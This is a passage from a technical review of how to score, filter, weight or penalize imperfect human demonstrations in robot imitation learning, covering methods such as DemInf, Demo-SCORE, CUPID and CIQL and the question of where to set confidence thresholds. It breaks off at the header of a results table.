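The better of the two scores nearly always matched or beat the full dataset, but nobody knows in advance which score will be better. SAL lowered success by 8 points in pick and place, and TED lowered it by 5 or 6 points in two of the simulated tasks. The gain in pushing a block, from 68% to 88%, could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 25 trials and the difference is 17 successes against 22. A real effect is more likely because both scores also beat the full dataset when the filter kept 50 or 150 demonstrations, and random selections of 100 averaged only 59%.

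Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose an even simpler score. They apply a Fourier transform to the position of the gripper along each of its three axes and add up the squared strengths of all the oscillations:

W = Σ_axes Σ_k |X(k)|²

X(k) is the strength of the k-th oscillation, and a high W counts as poor quality. Scoring 300 demonstrations took about 10 seconds, compared with 300 minutes for DemInf.

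Sojib and colleagues interpret W as a measure of oscillation and correction, but the formula gives every frequency the same weight. By Parseval's theorem, the sum equals T Σ ‖xₜ‖², where T is the number of time steps and ‖xₜ‖ is the gripper's distance from the origin. Repeating a movement at half speed therefore quadruples W, even though the movement is no jerkier. As written, the score depends heavily on how long a demonstration lasts. Duration may well be a good sign of skill in these data, because the beginners' recordings were long and full of retries. Sojib and colleagues compared W with path length and jerk but not with duration, so duration alone might work nearly as well.

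The filter helped most with data from the least skilled demonstrators. Sojib and colleagues used two simulated tasks, placing a can and fitting a square nut, and removed half of the 300 demonstrations for each. With data from 15 non-experts, success rose from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on the nut task. Policies that used camera images improved less on these data, from 5% to 21% and from 21% to 34%. With data from the more skilled operators in Mandlekar and colleagues' dataset, the changes ranged from a gain of 9 percentage points to a loss of 2. Averaged over all eight comparisons, success was 58% without filtering, 71% with DemInf and 74% with W. An oracle filter that used labels of operator skill reached only 72%, so these labels don't perfectly identify which demonstrations help a policy.

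The researchers also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, and the researchers used them to fine-tune π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. Keeping only the 60% of demonstrations with the lowest W raised average success from 15% to 38%, and all five participants' robots improved. DemInf raised the average to 27% but lowered one participant's result from 35% to 15%. The individual figures are rough because each robot had only 20 trials.

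All these scores are based on the assumption that skilled movement is smooth or quick. A smooth early release can therefore score well even though it teaches the wrong thing, and Bedi's audits examine this weakness directly. *Learning from the Best* describes smoothness as necessary but not sufficient, and assumes that someone has already removed the failures. Filtering by these scores also tends to remove examples of recovery, because a second attempt makes a recording longer and less even.

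### Learning from the policy's successes and failures

A demonstration can be smooth, successful and typical, and still be hard for a robot to copy. A person may reliably pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, for instance, while the robot keeps letting it slip. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, find such demonstrations by watching what the robot does with them. Their method, Demo-SCORE, starts from demonstrations that all succeeded:

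1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations. It needs a network that can represent several ways of doing the task.
2. Save copies of the policy at regular intervals during training, called checkpoints. Run each checkpoint in the task and record which rollouts succeed.
3. For every checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier on its rollouts. The classifier takes a single state and estimates the probability q(s) that it belongs to a successful rollout.
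4. Test these classifiers on the last checkpoint's rollouts and choose the one with the lowest loss.
5. Score each demonstration by averaging the classifier's output over its T states: c = (1/T) Σ q(sₜ).
6. Set the threshold τ to the classifier's average output over all the states in the rollouts that it trained on, and keep the demonstrations with c > τ.
7. Train the final policy on the demonstrations that remain.

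Suppose the classifier's output averages 0.8 over states from successful rollouts and 0.2 over states from failed ones, and 60% of the states come from successes. The threshold is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The filter keeps a demonstration that picks up the spoon by the handle and scores 0.75, and removes one that grips the edge and scores 0.40. Because the threshold comes from the rollouts, not the demonstrations, the share of demonstrations removed is not fixed in advance. In one simulated task it ranged from 16% to 67%, depending on the mixture of demonstrations.

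Chen and colleagues tested Demo-SCORE on two simulated tasks, inserting a peg with two arms and fitting the square nut. Averaged over the mixtures in each task, filtering raised success by 15 to 35 percentage points. On the nut task, success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. A common alternative, adding the robot's own successful rollouts to the unfiltered data, reached 88.2%. In four real tasks, with 30 trials each, the gains were 15 to 40 points and averaged almost 30. Demo-SCORE removed demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side, and demonstrations that grasped a marker by the edge of its cap.

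A fifth real task had five stages, including taking a cup from a dispenser and filling it with jellybeans. The first policy never completed it, so Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on the share of stages completed instead of on full success. After filtering, the robot completed the whole task in 20% of trials.

On the nut task, the researchers also varied the method's design:

| Version of Demo-SCORE | Average success |
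|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% |
| Scores short segments instead of whole demonstrations | 93.4% |
| Classifier takes the first 100 steps together | 95.8% |
| Almost no safeguards against overfitting in the classifier | 93.6% |
| No testing of classifiers on another checkpoint | 88.5% |
| 10 rollouts per training checkpoint instead of 100 | 92.0% |

Only the test on another checkpoint made much difference. Without it, the classifier can learn peculiarities of one checkpoint's rollouts that are unrelated to the demonstrations. Using fewer rollouts had little effect, which matters for real robots because each rollout takes time. However, even the version with the fewest rollouts used 80, because the final test still took 50.

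These simulated tasks suit Demo-SCORE well. Scripts produced many of the demonstrations, so the good and bad strategies took the robot through clearly different states. Agia and colleagues tried Demo-SCORE on demonstrations by people of mixed skill and found it relatively ineffective, because successful and failed rollouts passed through similar states. The method also can't learn anything if every rollout fails, as happened in the box task after the weight changed.

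A classifier can also associate failure with the wrong feature. In another of Agia and colleagues' tests, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations in front of a white background showed the horizontal pull, so the policy tended to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, and the upper book, if there was one, fell. Since the failures involved a stacked book, Demo-SCORE's classifier appeared to associate failure with the stacked book instead of the white background. A filter based on that classifier would discard the demonstrations that show how to handle a stacked book. The comparison put Demo-SCORE at a disadvantage, though, because in the real-robot experiments Agia and colleagues gave it rollouts from a single checkpoint and so omitted its cross-checkpoint test.

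### Influence functions

The most direct way to value a demonstration is to retrain the policy without it and see whether success rises or falls. With 300 demonstrations that would take 300 training runs. An influence function estimates the same change from a single trained policy, by asking what would happen if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. For a demonstration d, Agia and colleagues' method, CUPID, computes:

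Ψ(d) = −∇J(θ)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

ℓ(d) is the policy's average cloning loss on demonstration d, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. J(θ) is the policy's expected return, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. The product −C⁻¹∇ℓ(d) estimates how the network's parameters θ would shift if d had more weight, and ∇J(θ) converts that shift into a change in expected return. A positive Ψ means the demonstration helps.

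The return depends on the physics of the task, so nobody can differentiate it directly. CUPID instead uses a standard result from reinforcement learning, which estimates ∇J from m rollouts:

Ψ(d) ≈ (1/m) Σ_rollouts R · Σ e(s′, a′; d)

R is the rollout's return, and e(s′, a′; d) is the estimated increase in the log-probability of the robot's action a′ in state s′ if demonstration d were given more weight. A demonstration's score rises when it makes successes more likely and falls when it makes failures more likely.

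Suppose two rollouts succeed and one fails. A demonstration that raises the log-probabilities of the successes by 0.4 and 0.1, and of the failure by 0.3, scores (0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3)/3 = 0.07. One with effects of 0.1, 0 and 0.5 scores −0.13. Even if every rollout fails, the method can rank the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures last. CUPID doesn't set a threshold, so the user chooses how many of the highest-ranked demonstrations to keep.

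In practice the scores are rough because the gradients are too large to store for every pair, so CUPID compresses them by random projection and approximates C. For diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, it also has to use a substitute for the log-probability. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy. However, a ranking does not require exact values, and Agia and colleagues found that it settled after 25 to 100 rollouts.

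They first tested CUPID on three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, by people of mixed skill. DemInf selected the demonstrations with the best quality labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections matched or beat DemInf's. The value of filtering depended on the task:

- In lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough.
- In fitting the square nut, removing almost any demonstrations lowered success.
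- In two-armed transport, filtering helped considerably. A version that combined CUPID with a quality score beat the published result for the same type of policy, with less than a third of the demonstrations.

Quality scores helped in some real-robot tests but not others. When the task was to tie a rope in a figure-eight pattern and the demonstrations differed in skill, CUPID improved success by 38% on average, and adding a quality score helped further. In the box task, the original policy always failed after the weight changed, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. In the book task, CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%, but quality scores brought almost no improvement because they favored the more uniform horizontal pull. Agia and colleagues report that intuitive quality measures sometimes led to worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random.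 A quality score can systematically remove the strategy the robot needs, while random selection keeps the proportions of the strategies roughly the same.

CUPID's rollouts used the altered box, which gave it information that DemInf lacked. The result therefore supports testing a policy under the conditions in which it will be used as much as it supports influence functions. The selected data was also useful for a policy other than the one that produced the scores. Fine-tuning π0, a large pretrained robot model, on demonstrations chosen with a small policy improved its results on both the rope and the box task.

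Other researchers have had less success with CUPID. In Sojib and colleagues' eight comparisons, using CUPID's scores to remove half of the demonstrations lowered average success from 58% to 53%. On the nut task with camera images and non-experts' demonstrations, success fell from 21% to 8%. The scoring also took six hours. These results suggest that CUPID's performance depends strongly on the data and on how users set it up.

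CUPID scores each demonstration separately, which is a known weakness. If ten nearly identical demonstrations all score well, it keeps all ten, even if they crowd out the only good one from an unusual starting position. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing which rollouts the demonstrations support. Two demonstrations can have the same total score but support different rollouts. TUCO chooses demonstrations one at a time, favoring high-scoring ones whose pattern of support differs from that of the demonstrations already chosen.

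Zhu and colleagues tested this by choosing simulated demonstrations to supplement a few real ones. For each of three real tasks, they had 10 successful robot runs and selected 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. Average success was 25.8% with all the simulated data and also with a random half, 73.3% with CUPID's half, and 85.8% with TUCO's. Most of the gain therefore came from using a score at all, and less from using TUCO's instead of CUPID's. When the researchers selected data from one simulator for use in another, TUCO's average advantage over CUPID's ranking was only 2.1 points, rising to 3.0 when they kept a quarter of the data or less. This increase is consistent with redundancy mattering most when few demonstrations are kept.

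### Comparison with a few trusted demonstrations

Rollouts are unnecessary if someone can supply a few demonstrations that are known to be good. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score the other demonstrations by how much training on them should help a policy predict the trusted ones. Let g(s, a) be the gradient of log π(a | s; θ), scaled to length 1. For each state-action pair, the score is:

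score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a), taken over all trusted pairs (s′, a′)

The dot product is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, so that a training step on one pair also improves the prediction for the other. It is 0 if the pairs are unrelated, and negative if training on one worsens the prediction for the other. Lee and colleagues use the highest value instead of the average because a good example of grasping should not score lower for being unlike placing. They then average the scores over each demonstration and keep the top N.

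The filter worked better when it averaged confidence over whole demonstrations. When it selected single pairs instead, it picked too many grasping moments and dropped the reaching movements that lead up to them. In a banana-grasping task on a real robot, selecting single pairs gave worse policies than the full method, and so did averaging over the trusted data.

The main tests used 10 trusted successes per task. In simulation, the training data contained 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to place a can. After filtering, 99.4% of the remaining state-action pairs came from successes, and the policy succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. In the banana task, with 60 successes and 40 failures, 83.6% of the remaining pairs came from successes, and the policy succeeded in 86.7% of rollouts, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method.

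Both tests were easier than most practical cases because Lee and colleagues set N to the true number of successes, which a user would not normally know. A user with success labels could remove the failures without a score. A more informative experiment used training data with no failures. The trusted demonstrations showed a robot moving a banana, and the training data showed it moving peaches, mangoes, snacks and gum. A policy trained on the top half of these 80 demonstrations moved the banana in 93.3% of trials, much more often than the policy trained on all 80. The filter selected demonstrations relevant to a new task, which could not be done with success labels.

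The method can also use rollouts if there are no trusted demonstrations. In a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran the policy trained on unfiltered data 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures, and training on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations out of 150 improved the policy. Like CUPID, this version needs someone to label the rollouts.

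The table lists what each method needs besides the demonstrations, and what condition its scores depend on. The numbers are those used in the experiments.

| Method | Additional requirement | Scores are useful if |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by an earlier policy | None | The good action is the most common one in each state |
| DemInf | None | Good demonstrators act predictably |
| SAL and TED | None (TED uses gripper contact) | Skilled movement is smooth |
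| Frequency-spectrum score W | None | Skilled demonstrations are smooth or short |
| Demo-SCORE | 80 to 400 labeled rollouts, with both successes and failures | Good and bad strategies lead through different states |
| CUPID | 25 to 100 labeled rollouts | The rollouts resemble the conditions of use, and the influence estimates are accurate enough to rank |
| TUCO | 10 to 100 labeled rollouts | The same as for CUPID |
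| Quality over Quantity | 10 to 20 trusted demonstrations, or labeled rollouts | The trusted examples cover the behavior that the robot needs |

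## Where should the threshold be set?

Because no score ranks every demonstration correctly, raising the threshold removes good demonstrations along with bad ones. The best threshold depends on how harmful the bad demonstrations are and how many demonstrations there are before filtering.

### A model with one state

This invented model illustrates the trade-off numerically and is not a published result. N demonstrations all pass through the same state, and the policy learns the average of the actions recorded there, as in behavior cloning with a squared loss. A fraction g of the demonstrations are good, meaning their actions are correct apart from random noise with standard deviation σ. The rest are bad, with the same noise plus a constant error b. The filter keeps each good demonstration with probability t and each bad one with probability f, and raising the threshold lowers both.

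The expected number of demonstrations kept, n, and the share of them that are bad, ε, are:

n = N(gt + (1 − g)f)

ε = (1 − g)fN / n

The share ε is the contamination rate. The bad demonstrations pull the average action away from the correct one by εb, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this error. Chance adds a second error, which shrinks as n grows. Each kept action has a variance of σ² from the noise, plus ε(1 − ε)b² because it may or may not come from a bad demonstration. The expected squared error of the average is therefore about:

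(εb)² + (σ² + ε(1 − ε)b²)/n

The table uses 100 demonstrations, of which 60% are good, with b = σ = 1.

| Filter | t | f | Kept | Contamination | Error from bad data | Error from chance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100 | 40% | 0.160 | 0.012 | 0.172 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 62 | 13% | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.01 | 18 | 2% | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

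The moderate filter cuts the error by four-fifths. The strict filter removes almost all the bad data but leaves so few demonstrations that chance adds more error than the filtering removes. With 1,000 demonstrations instead of 100, the strict filter would have the lower error, 0.006 compared with 0.018 for the moderate filter. The threshold can therefore be higher when the dataset is larger.

Filtering does not always reduce the error. If the bad actions are off by only b = 0.2, the error is 0.0165 without a filter and 0.0169 with the moderate one. The two errors are equal when b is about 0.21, roughly a fifth of the noise. Below that, slightly wrong demonstrations are worth keeping because they help average out the noise.

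Filtering multiplies the ratio of bad to good demonstrations by f/t, so a filter cleans the data only if f is less than t. The moderate filter changes the ratio from 40:60 to 8:54. A filter that keeps good and bad demonstrations equally often leaves the ratio unchanged and only shrinks the dataset.

The model's most important omission is coverage, since every demonstration in it passes through the same state. In a real task, all the demonstrations from an unusual starting corner might score low, and a slightly higher threshold could remove them all, leaving the policy nothing to average there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Demo-SCORE may narrow the range of states a policy can handle. They recommend it for the final stage of training on a particular task, but not for pretraining, where breadth can be useful.

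The model also leaves out compounding error and assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. In practice, bad demonstrations pass because they have features that the filter scores highly. If the bad actions pointed in different directions, they would partly cancel out, and filtering would matter less than the table suggests.

### When bad demonstrations become the majority

As contamination rises, a policy that averages the demonstrated actions gets gradually worse, but one that always takes the most common action can change abruptly. If the only choice during the lift is whether to keep the gripper closed or open it, cutting contamination from 55% to 45% turns constant failure into constant success, and cutting it further to 5% has no additional effect on that choice.

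Even a weak filter can turn a minority of good demonstrations into a majority. If 60 of 100 demonstrations are bad, a filter that keeps 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones leaves 36 good and 30 bad. A score that favors bad demonstrations can have the opposite effect. If 40 of 100 are bad, keeping 60% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones leaves 36 good and 38 bad, so a policy trained on the filtered data fails, although one trained on all the data would have worked.

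The change is less sharp when there are few demonstrations, because most of them can be bad by chance. At 40% contamination, bad demonstrations outnumber good ones in about 13% of random samples of 20, but in fewer than 2% of samples of 100. A strict filter can therefore lower contamination but leave too few demonstrations for a reliable majority of good ones.

In the box task of Agia and colleagues, the policy also learned only the majority strategy. When trained on the original mixture, it only slid the box, although the box was picked up first in a third of the demonstrations and a diffusion policy can represent several strategies. The experiment doesn't show that the policy's strategy changes at exactly one half.

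### What a score of 0.6 means

A threshold of 0.6 seems to say that a demonstration should be at least 60% likely to be good. It means that only if the score is calibrated, so that 60% of the demonstrations with a score of 0.6 really are good, and likewise for every other score:

P(good | c) = c

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) applies this definition to large robot models that take images and instructions as input. Here c is the policy's confidence, and the outcome is whether the robot completes the task. The paper measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups cases with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its success rate. Suppose 50 demonstrations have an average score of 0.9 but only 70% are good, and another 50 have an average score of 0.4 but only 30% are good. The gaps are 0.2 and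 0.1, so the calibration error is their average, 0.15.

Many confidence scores are not probabilities. Chernova and Veloso trained four kinds of classifier on the same data and calculated confidence thresholds for each. All four had accuracies between 98.5% and 99.1%, but their thresholds ranged from −69 to 335, so using one classifier's threshold with another would have kept everything or nothing.

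Platt scaling is a common way to turn such a score into a probability. It takes a set of cases whose outcomes are known and fits two numbers, α and β, in this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

With α = 8 and β = −6, a raw score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.77, 0.75 becomes 0.50, and 0.6 becomes 0.23. A threshold of 0.6 on the raw scores would admit demonstrations that are probably bad. *VLAConf* (2026) uses the same formula to convert a robot model's raw score into the probability that the current attempt will succeed.

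As long as α is positive, Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a filter that keeps the top half will keep the same demonstrations. But the scaling can greatly change which demonstrations pass a fixed threshold.

A calibrated score can still be useless for ranking. If 60% of the demonstrations are good, a program that gives every demonstration a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the good ones from the bad. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random good demonstration scores higher than a random bad one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

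*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how well the robot model OpenVLA's confidence in its own actions separated successful from failed attempts at ten simulated tasks. The AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Platt scaling could not have fixed this, because it can only preserve or reverse the order of the attempts by confidence. Further training on the outcomes of past attempts raised the AUROC to 0.73, but the robot's average success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

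Zollo and Zemel found that averaging a policy's confidence over all the steps so far separated successes from failures better than using the current step alone, but generally increased the calibration error. Averaging lowered the scores of failed attempts, but they were still much higher than the attempts' actual chance of success.

Zollo and Zemel also found that calibration changes during a task. OpenVLA's calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through, then leveled off or rose. Late in a failed attempt, the policy could still assign high confidence to its next movement after success had become impossible. They therefore sketch a threshold that varies with progress, set at the 10th percentile of confidence for each stage. If scores for single state-action pairs in demonstrations drift similarly, a fixed threshold will be strict at one stage of the task and lenient at another.

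Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't determine the best threshold. In the one-state model, suppose the moderate filter has kept 62 demonstrations, 8 of them bad, and another becomes available. Adding it reduces the error only if its probability of being good is at least about 0.80. With ten times as many demonstrations of each kind, this minimum rises to about 0.86, because there is less noise left to average out. If b is only 0.2, any demonstration is worth adding. A threshold of 0.5 may seem natural, but it would be wrong in all three cases.

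### Ways to choose the threshold

The simplest rule is to use the same cut-off score for every dataset. This removes more from a poor dataset than from a good one, but it requires scores that are comparable across datasets. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate how much time separates two moments in a demonstration. If two seconds pass but the network estimates only half a second, that stretch gets a penalty of 1.5 seconds. *SCIZOR* then spreads the penalties over the state-action pairs, combines them with the average for the whole demonstration, and removes pairs whose combined penalty is above the threshold.

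SCIZOR chose its threshold by removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the data from two collections and training policies on the rest. Removing 30% worked best for one collection and 10% for the other. A cut-off of 0.58 came close to both, removing about 29% and 12%, so SCIZOR used it in all its experiments. However, 30% was the largest share tested, so the best amount for the first collection may be higher.

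A third collection provides a better test because it was not used to choose the cut-off. It consisted of robot runs in which people had sometimes stepped in to help. The cut-off removed only 4.7% of this data, and together with a filter for near-duplicates it raised the success rate by 33 percentage points, to 80%. Policies trained with either filter alone succeeded about 64% of the time, so the cut-off accounts for only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues describe their choice of threshold as empirical and warn that the method may become less effective if poor demonstrations dominate.

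Another rule is to keep a fixed fraction of the demonstrations, such as the 50% or 60% that Sojib and colleagues kept. This needs only a ranking and guarantees a certain amount of training data, but it ignores how much of the data is good. With a perfect ranking, keeping the top 60 of 100 demonstrations works well if 60 are good, but if only 30 are good, half of the kept data is bad, and if 90 are good, the filter discards a third of the good ones.

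Cutting at the average score has a similar weakness, because it removes about half of the demonstrations when scores are spread evenly around the average, even if all of them are good. Demo-SCORE avoids this by averaging over the policy's rollouts instead of the demonstrations.

Some methods require the user to specify how many demonstrations to trust, as *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* does. The user usually has to guess, and guessing too high can increase the error more than guessing too low. In the one-state model with b = σ = 1 and a perfect ranking, keeping exactly the 60 good demonstrations gives an error of 0.017. Keeping only 40 raises it to 0.025, while keeping 80 raises it to 0.077. When the bad demonstrations are only slightly wrong, guessing too high increases the error less than guessing too low.

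The most direct approach is to train a policy at each of several thresholds, run them all, and choose the threshold whose policy succeeds most often. This measures the filter's overall effect on task success, including any harm from lost coverage, but it requires training and testing many policies. Agia and colleagues trained 500 policies to compare methods and amounts of filtering in simulation, and still left the question of how many demonstrations to keep to later work.

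Choosing the threshold by rollouts can also exaggerate the benefit of filtering. With 25 rollouts, the measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds 70% of the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If five thresholds all produce policies with that true success rate, the highest of the five measured rates will on average be about 11 points too high. A fair estimate requires new rollouts of the policy trained with the chosen threshold.

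### Thresholds on single decisions

Before researchers used thresholds to filter robot datasets in this way, they used them to decide when an agent should act on what it had learned from people. These thresholds apply to the agent's confidence in its own action, but researchers face the same problem of where to set them.

In a 2009 article, Chernova and Veloso describe an agent that asks a teacher for help when its confidence is low. They explain that a single fixed threshold can be too strict where the situations that call for different actions are easy to tell apart. In one of their examples, the agent would have asked for help with 28% of the points even though it classified all of them correctly. The same threshold can be too lenient where the situations overlap, so that the agent acts when it should ask.

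Their solution gives each boundary between actions its own threshold. The agent trains on some of the demonstrated actions and then predicts the rest. The threshold for a boundary is the average confidence of the wrong predictions made there. If the agent made three mistakes with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.6, and the agent will ask for help whenever its confidence is at or below that. If it made no mistakes, the threshold is zero. In a separate test, the agent asks for help when its distance from the nearest demonstrated state is more than three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbor.

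Chernova and Veloso tested this in a driving simulator, where a car traveling at 60 miles per hour had to change lanes to avoid slower traffic.

| How the teacher's input was chosen | Demonstrated actions | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher decides when to demonstrate | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asks, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asks, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
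| Agent asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

Separate thresholds halved the number of demonstrated actions compared with a single fixed threshold, even though the researchers had chosen the best fixed threshold by hand from several trials. Every method started from the same 300 actions, so the agent's own requests fell by a larger proportion, from about 700 to about 200. No threshold eliminated collisions, because the agent was sometimes confident when it was wrong. Only the teacher's corrections eliminated them. All the results come from one teacher, who was also one of the researchers.

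Wang and Taylor (2017), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations*, studied an agent that can't ask for help but can learn from rewards. Their method, CHAT, uses demonstrations as advice for the early stages of learning:

1. Record a person or another agent doing the task.
2. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state and to give a confidence for the prediction.
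3. At each step, consult the classifier with probability Φ. Follow its advice if the confidence is at least the threshold, and otherwise take a default action.
4. When not consulting the classifier, usually take the action that has the highest learned value, and occasionally a random one.
5. Reduce Φ gradually, so that the agent relies more and more on its own experience.

An earlier method, HAT, works like CHAT but follows the advice regardless of confidence. Wang and Taylor compared the two in a version of the video game *Super Mario*, using about 15 minutes of play by one person. They tried CHAT with three types of classifier, with thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.85, and all three versions did better than HAT and than learning without demonstrations. One version used a decision tree, as HAT does, so the type of classifier does not explain CHAT's advantage. None of the agents reached the person's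 average score in the time available.

The second test was Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The table shows how much each method improved the agent's initial performance over learning from scratch.

| Demonstrator | Average time in possession | Gain with HAT | Gain with CHAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, simple strategy | 10.5 s | 2.53 | 3.42 |
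| Person, varied strategy | 10.1 s | 2.26 | 3.37 |
| Novice | 7.5 s | 1.44 | 3.49 |
| Trained agent | 10.1 s | 3.26 | 4.55 |

CHAT's advantage over HAT was largest with the novice, whose demonstrations helped CHAT as much as those of the better players. This suggests that the threshold blocked much of the bad advice. But this comparison isolates the threshold's effect less well than the *Mario* test, because here CHAT and HAT used different types of classifier. CHAT's confidence also measures only how predictable the demonstrator is, so a novice's consistent mistakes would still pass the threshold.

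Wang and Taylor also examined how the threshold affects the classifier's advice. They recorded a trained agent that followed a fixed policy, trained the classifier on the recordings, and checked how often its advice matched what the agent did. Raising the threshold made the advice match more often but reduced how much the classifier gave. At a very high threshold, the advice nearly always matched, but the classifier rarely gave any. Filtering involves the same trade-off between quality and quantity. Wang and Taylor chose their thresholds by trial, using 0.8 for *Mario* and 0.9 for Keepaway.

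In Keepaway, they then combined five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9, instead of choosing one. Each threshold that a piece of advice passes gives it a vote weighted by that threshold. Advice with a confidence of 0.75 passes three thresholds and scores 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.8, while advice with a confidence of 0.95 passes all five and scores 3.5. The combination performed better than the best single threshold but took about five times the computation.

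Users also have to tune how fast Φ falls. *Team learning from human demonstration with coordination confidence* (Banerjee, Vittanala and Taylor, 2019) explains that if Φ falls too fast, the agent relies on its own experience too early and its performance dips. If it falls too slowly, the demonstrator's limitations hold the agent back. The paper also describes a successor, Wang and Taylor's DRoP, which needs neither a schedule nor a fixed threshold. DRoP keeps one confidence for the demonstrations and another for the agent's own experience in each state, and updates them according to the rewards that follow. The agent then chooses between the two at random, favoring the one with the higher confidence. Consistently bad advice can pass CHAT's threshold indefinitely, but in DRoP it loses influence as poor rewards follow.

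## Is discarding better than weighting, penalizing or correcting?

A confidence threshold keeps or discards each demonstration based on an uncertain score. Training can instead give a doubtful demonstration less weight, teach the agent to avoid the behavior it shows, or replace its actions with better ones. In the most direct comparison, on a simulated grasping task, discarding bad data helped a great deal, weighting the rest helped slightly more, and penalizing the bad data helped most. Other experiments favor discarding, and the best choice depends heavily on how accurate the scores are.

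### The case for each treatment

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey give a single loss that covers three of the four treatments:

L(θ) = −Σ Σ R(s, a′) · log π(a′ | s; θ)

The first sum runs over the recorded pairs (s, a), and the second over a set C(s, a) of actions that the policy may learn in that state. R ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much each of these actions counts. In ordinary behavior cloning, C contains only the recorded action and R is always 1. Filtering sets R to 0 for low-scoring data, and weighting uses values between 0 and 1. Repair enlarges C to include actions that nobody demonstrated.

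Penalizing would require a negative R, which doesn't work with this loss. With R = −1, the term for a bad action becomes log π, which falls without limit as the policy's probability for that action approaches zero. Training could keep lowering the loss this way while neglecting the good actions. The penalizing methods described below therefore let the agent practice the task and give it a lower reward for resembling the bad data.

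Discarding below a threshold works well when scores rank demonstrations correctly but are inaccurate as probabilities. Suppose 60 good demonstrations all score 0.7 and 40 bad ones all score 0.4. A threshold of 0.6 removes every bad demonstration. Weighting by the scores gives the bad ones a total weight of 40 × 0.4 = 16 and the good ones 60 × 0.7 = 42, so the bad ones still make up 28% of the training data by weight.

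Weighting is better than discarding when a confidence threshold would remove every demonstration from one starting corner, because it keeps some data there. But if those demonstrations all have the same score, weighting does not make that corner's data any cleaner, because it leaves the proportions of good and bad actions unchanged.

Penalties can use failures to teach an agent where not to go. Repair suits a demonstration that reached a useful state but contains a slightly wrong action. It has the same aim as DAgger's corrections, but no expert supplies the right action, so that action has to be guessed.

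### Three treatments of the same human data

*Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three of these treatments on human demonstrations. Operators had 25 seconds per attempt to grasp an object with a simulated robot arm. The researchers sorted the recordings by length into 30 fast successes (5 to 7.5 seconds), 30 slow successes (10 to 20 seconds) and 30 failures that ran out of time.

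Their method, CIQL, scores each step by its direction. The approach angle θ is the angle between the gripper's movement and a straight line to the target. A step directly toward the target has an angle of 0°, and a step directly away from it has an angle of 180°. The user sets a *noise angle* θₙ, and any step with a larger angle counts as noise and has a confidence of 0. Below it, the confidence falls smoothly:

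w(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(θ/θₙ − 0.5)))

The constant k sets how steeply confidence falls as the angle grows. With θₙ = 60° and k = 6, a step at 15° has a confidence of 0.82, one at 30° has 0.50, and one at 45° has 0.18. The noise angle therefore acts as a threshold on individual steps.

All versions used inverse soft-Q learning. Like GAIL, this method lets the agent practice in the simulator, but it learns one function that represents both the reward and the policy, so it needs no contest between two networks. Bu and colleagues compared the untreated method with three others:

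- Filtering deletes the noise and counts all remaining steps equally.
- Filtering with weights also scales each remaining step by w/α, as 2IWIL does.
- Penalizing adds bad behavior to the agent's side of the comparison, as IC-GAIL does.

Under the penalizing version, the learned reward for a step has the form:

r = 2(w − α · ρ_agent / ρ_demo)

ρ_agent and ρ_demo are the step's frequencies in the agent's behavior and in the demonstrations. For noise, w is 0, so the reward is negative and becomes more negative as the agent takes the step more often.

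Bu and colleagues trained on eight combinations of the data with a noise angle of 60° and tested each method with ten random seeds and 100 attempts per seed. The average success rate was about 43% without treatment. Filtering raised it by 26.8 percentage points to about 70%, filtering with weights by 30.1 points to about 73%, and penalizing by 40.3 points to about 83%. The table gives success rates in percent for the five combinations that contained 30 demonstrations of one or two kinds.

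| Demonstrations | No treatment | Filtering | Penalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
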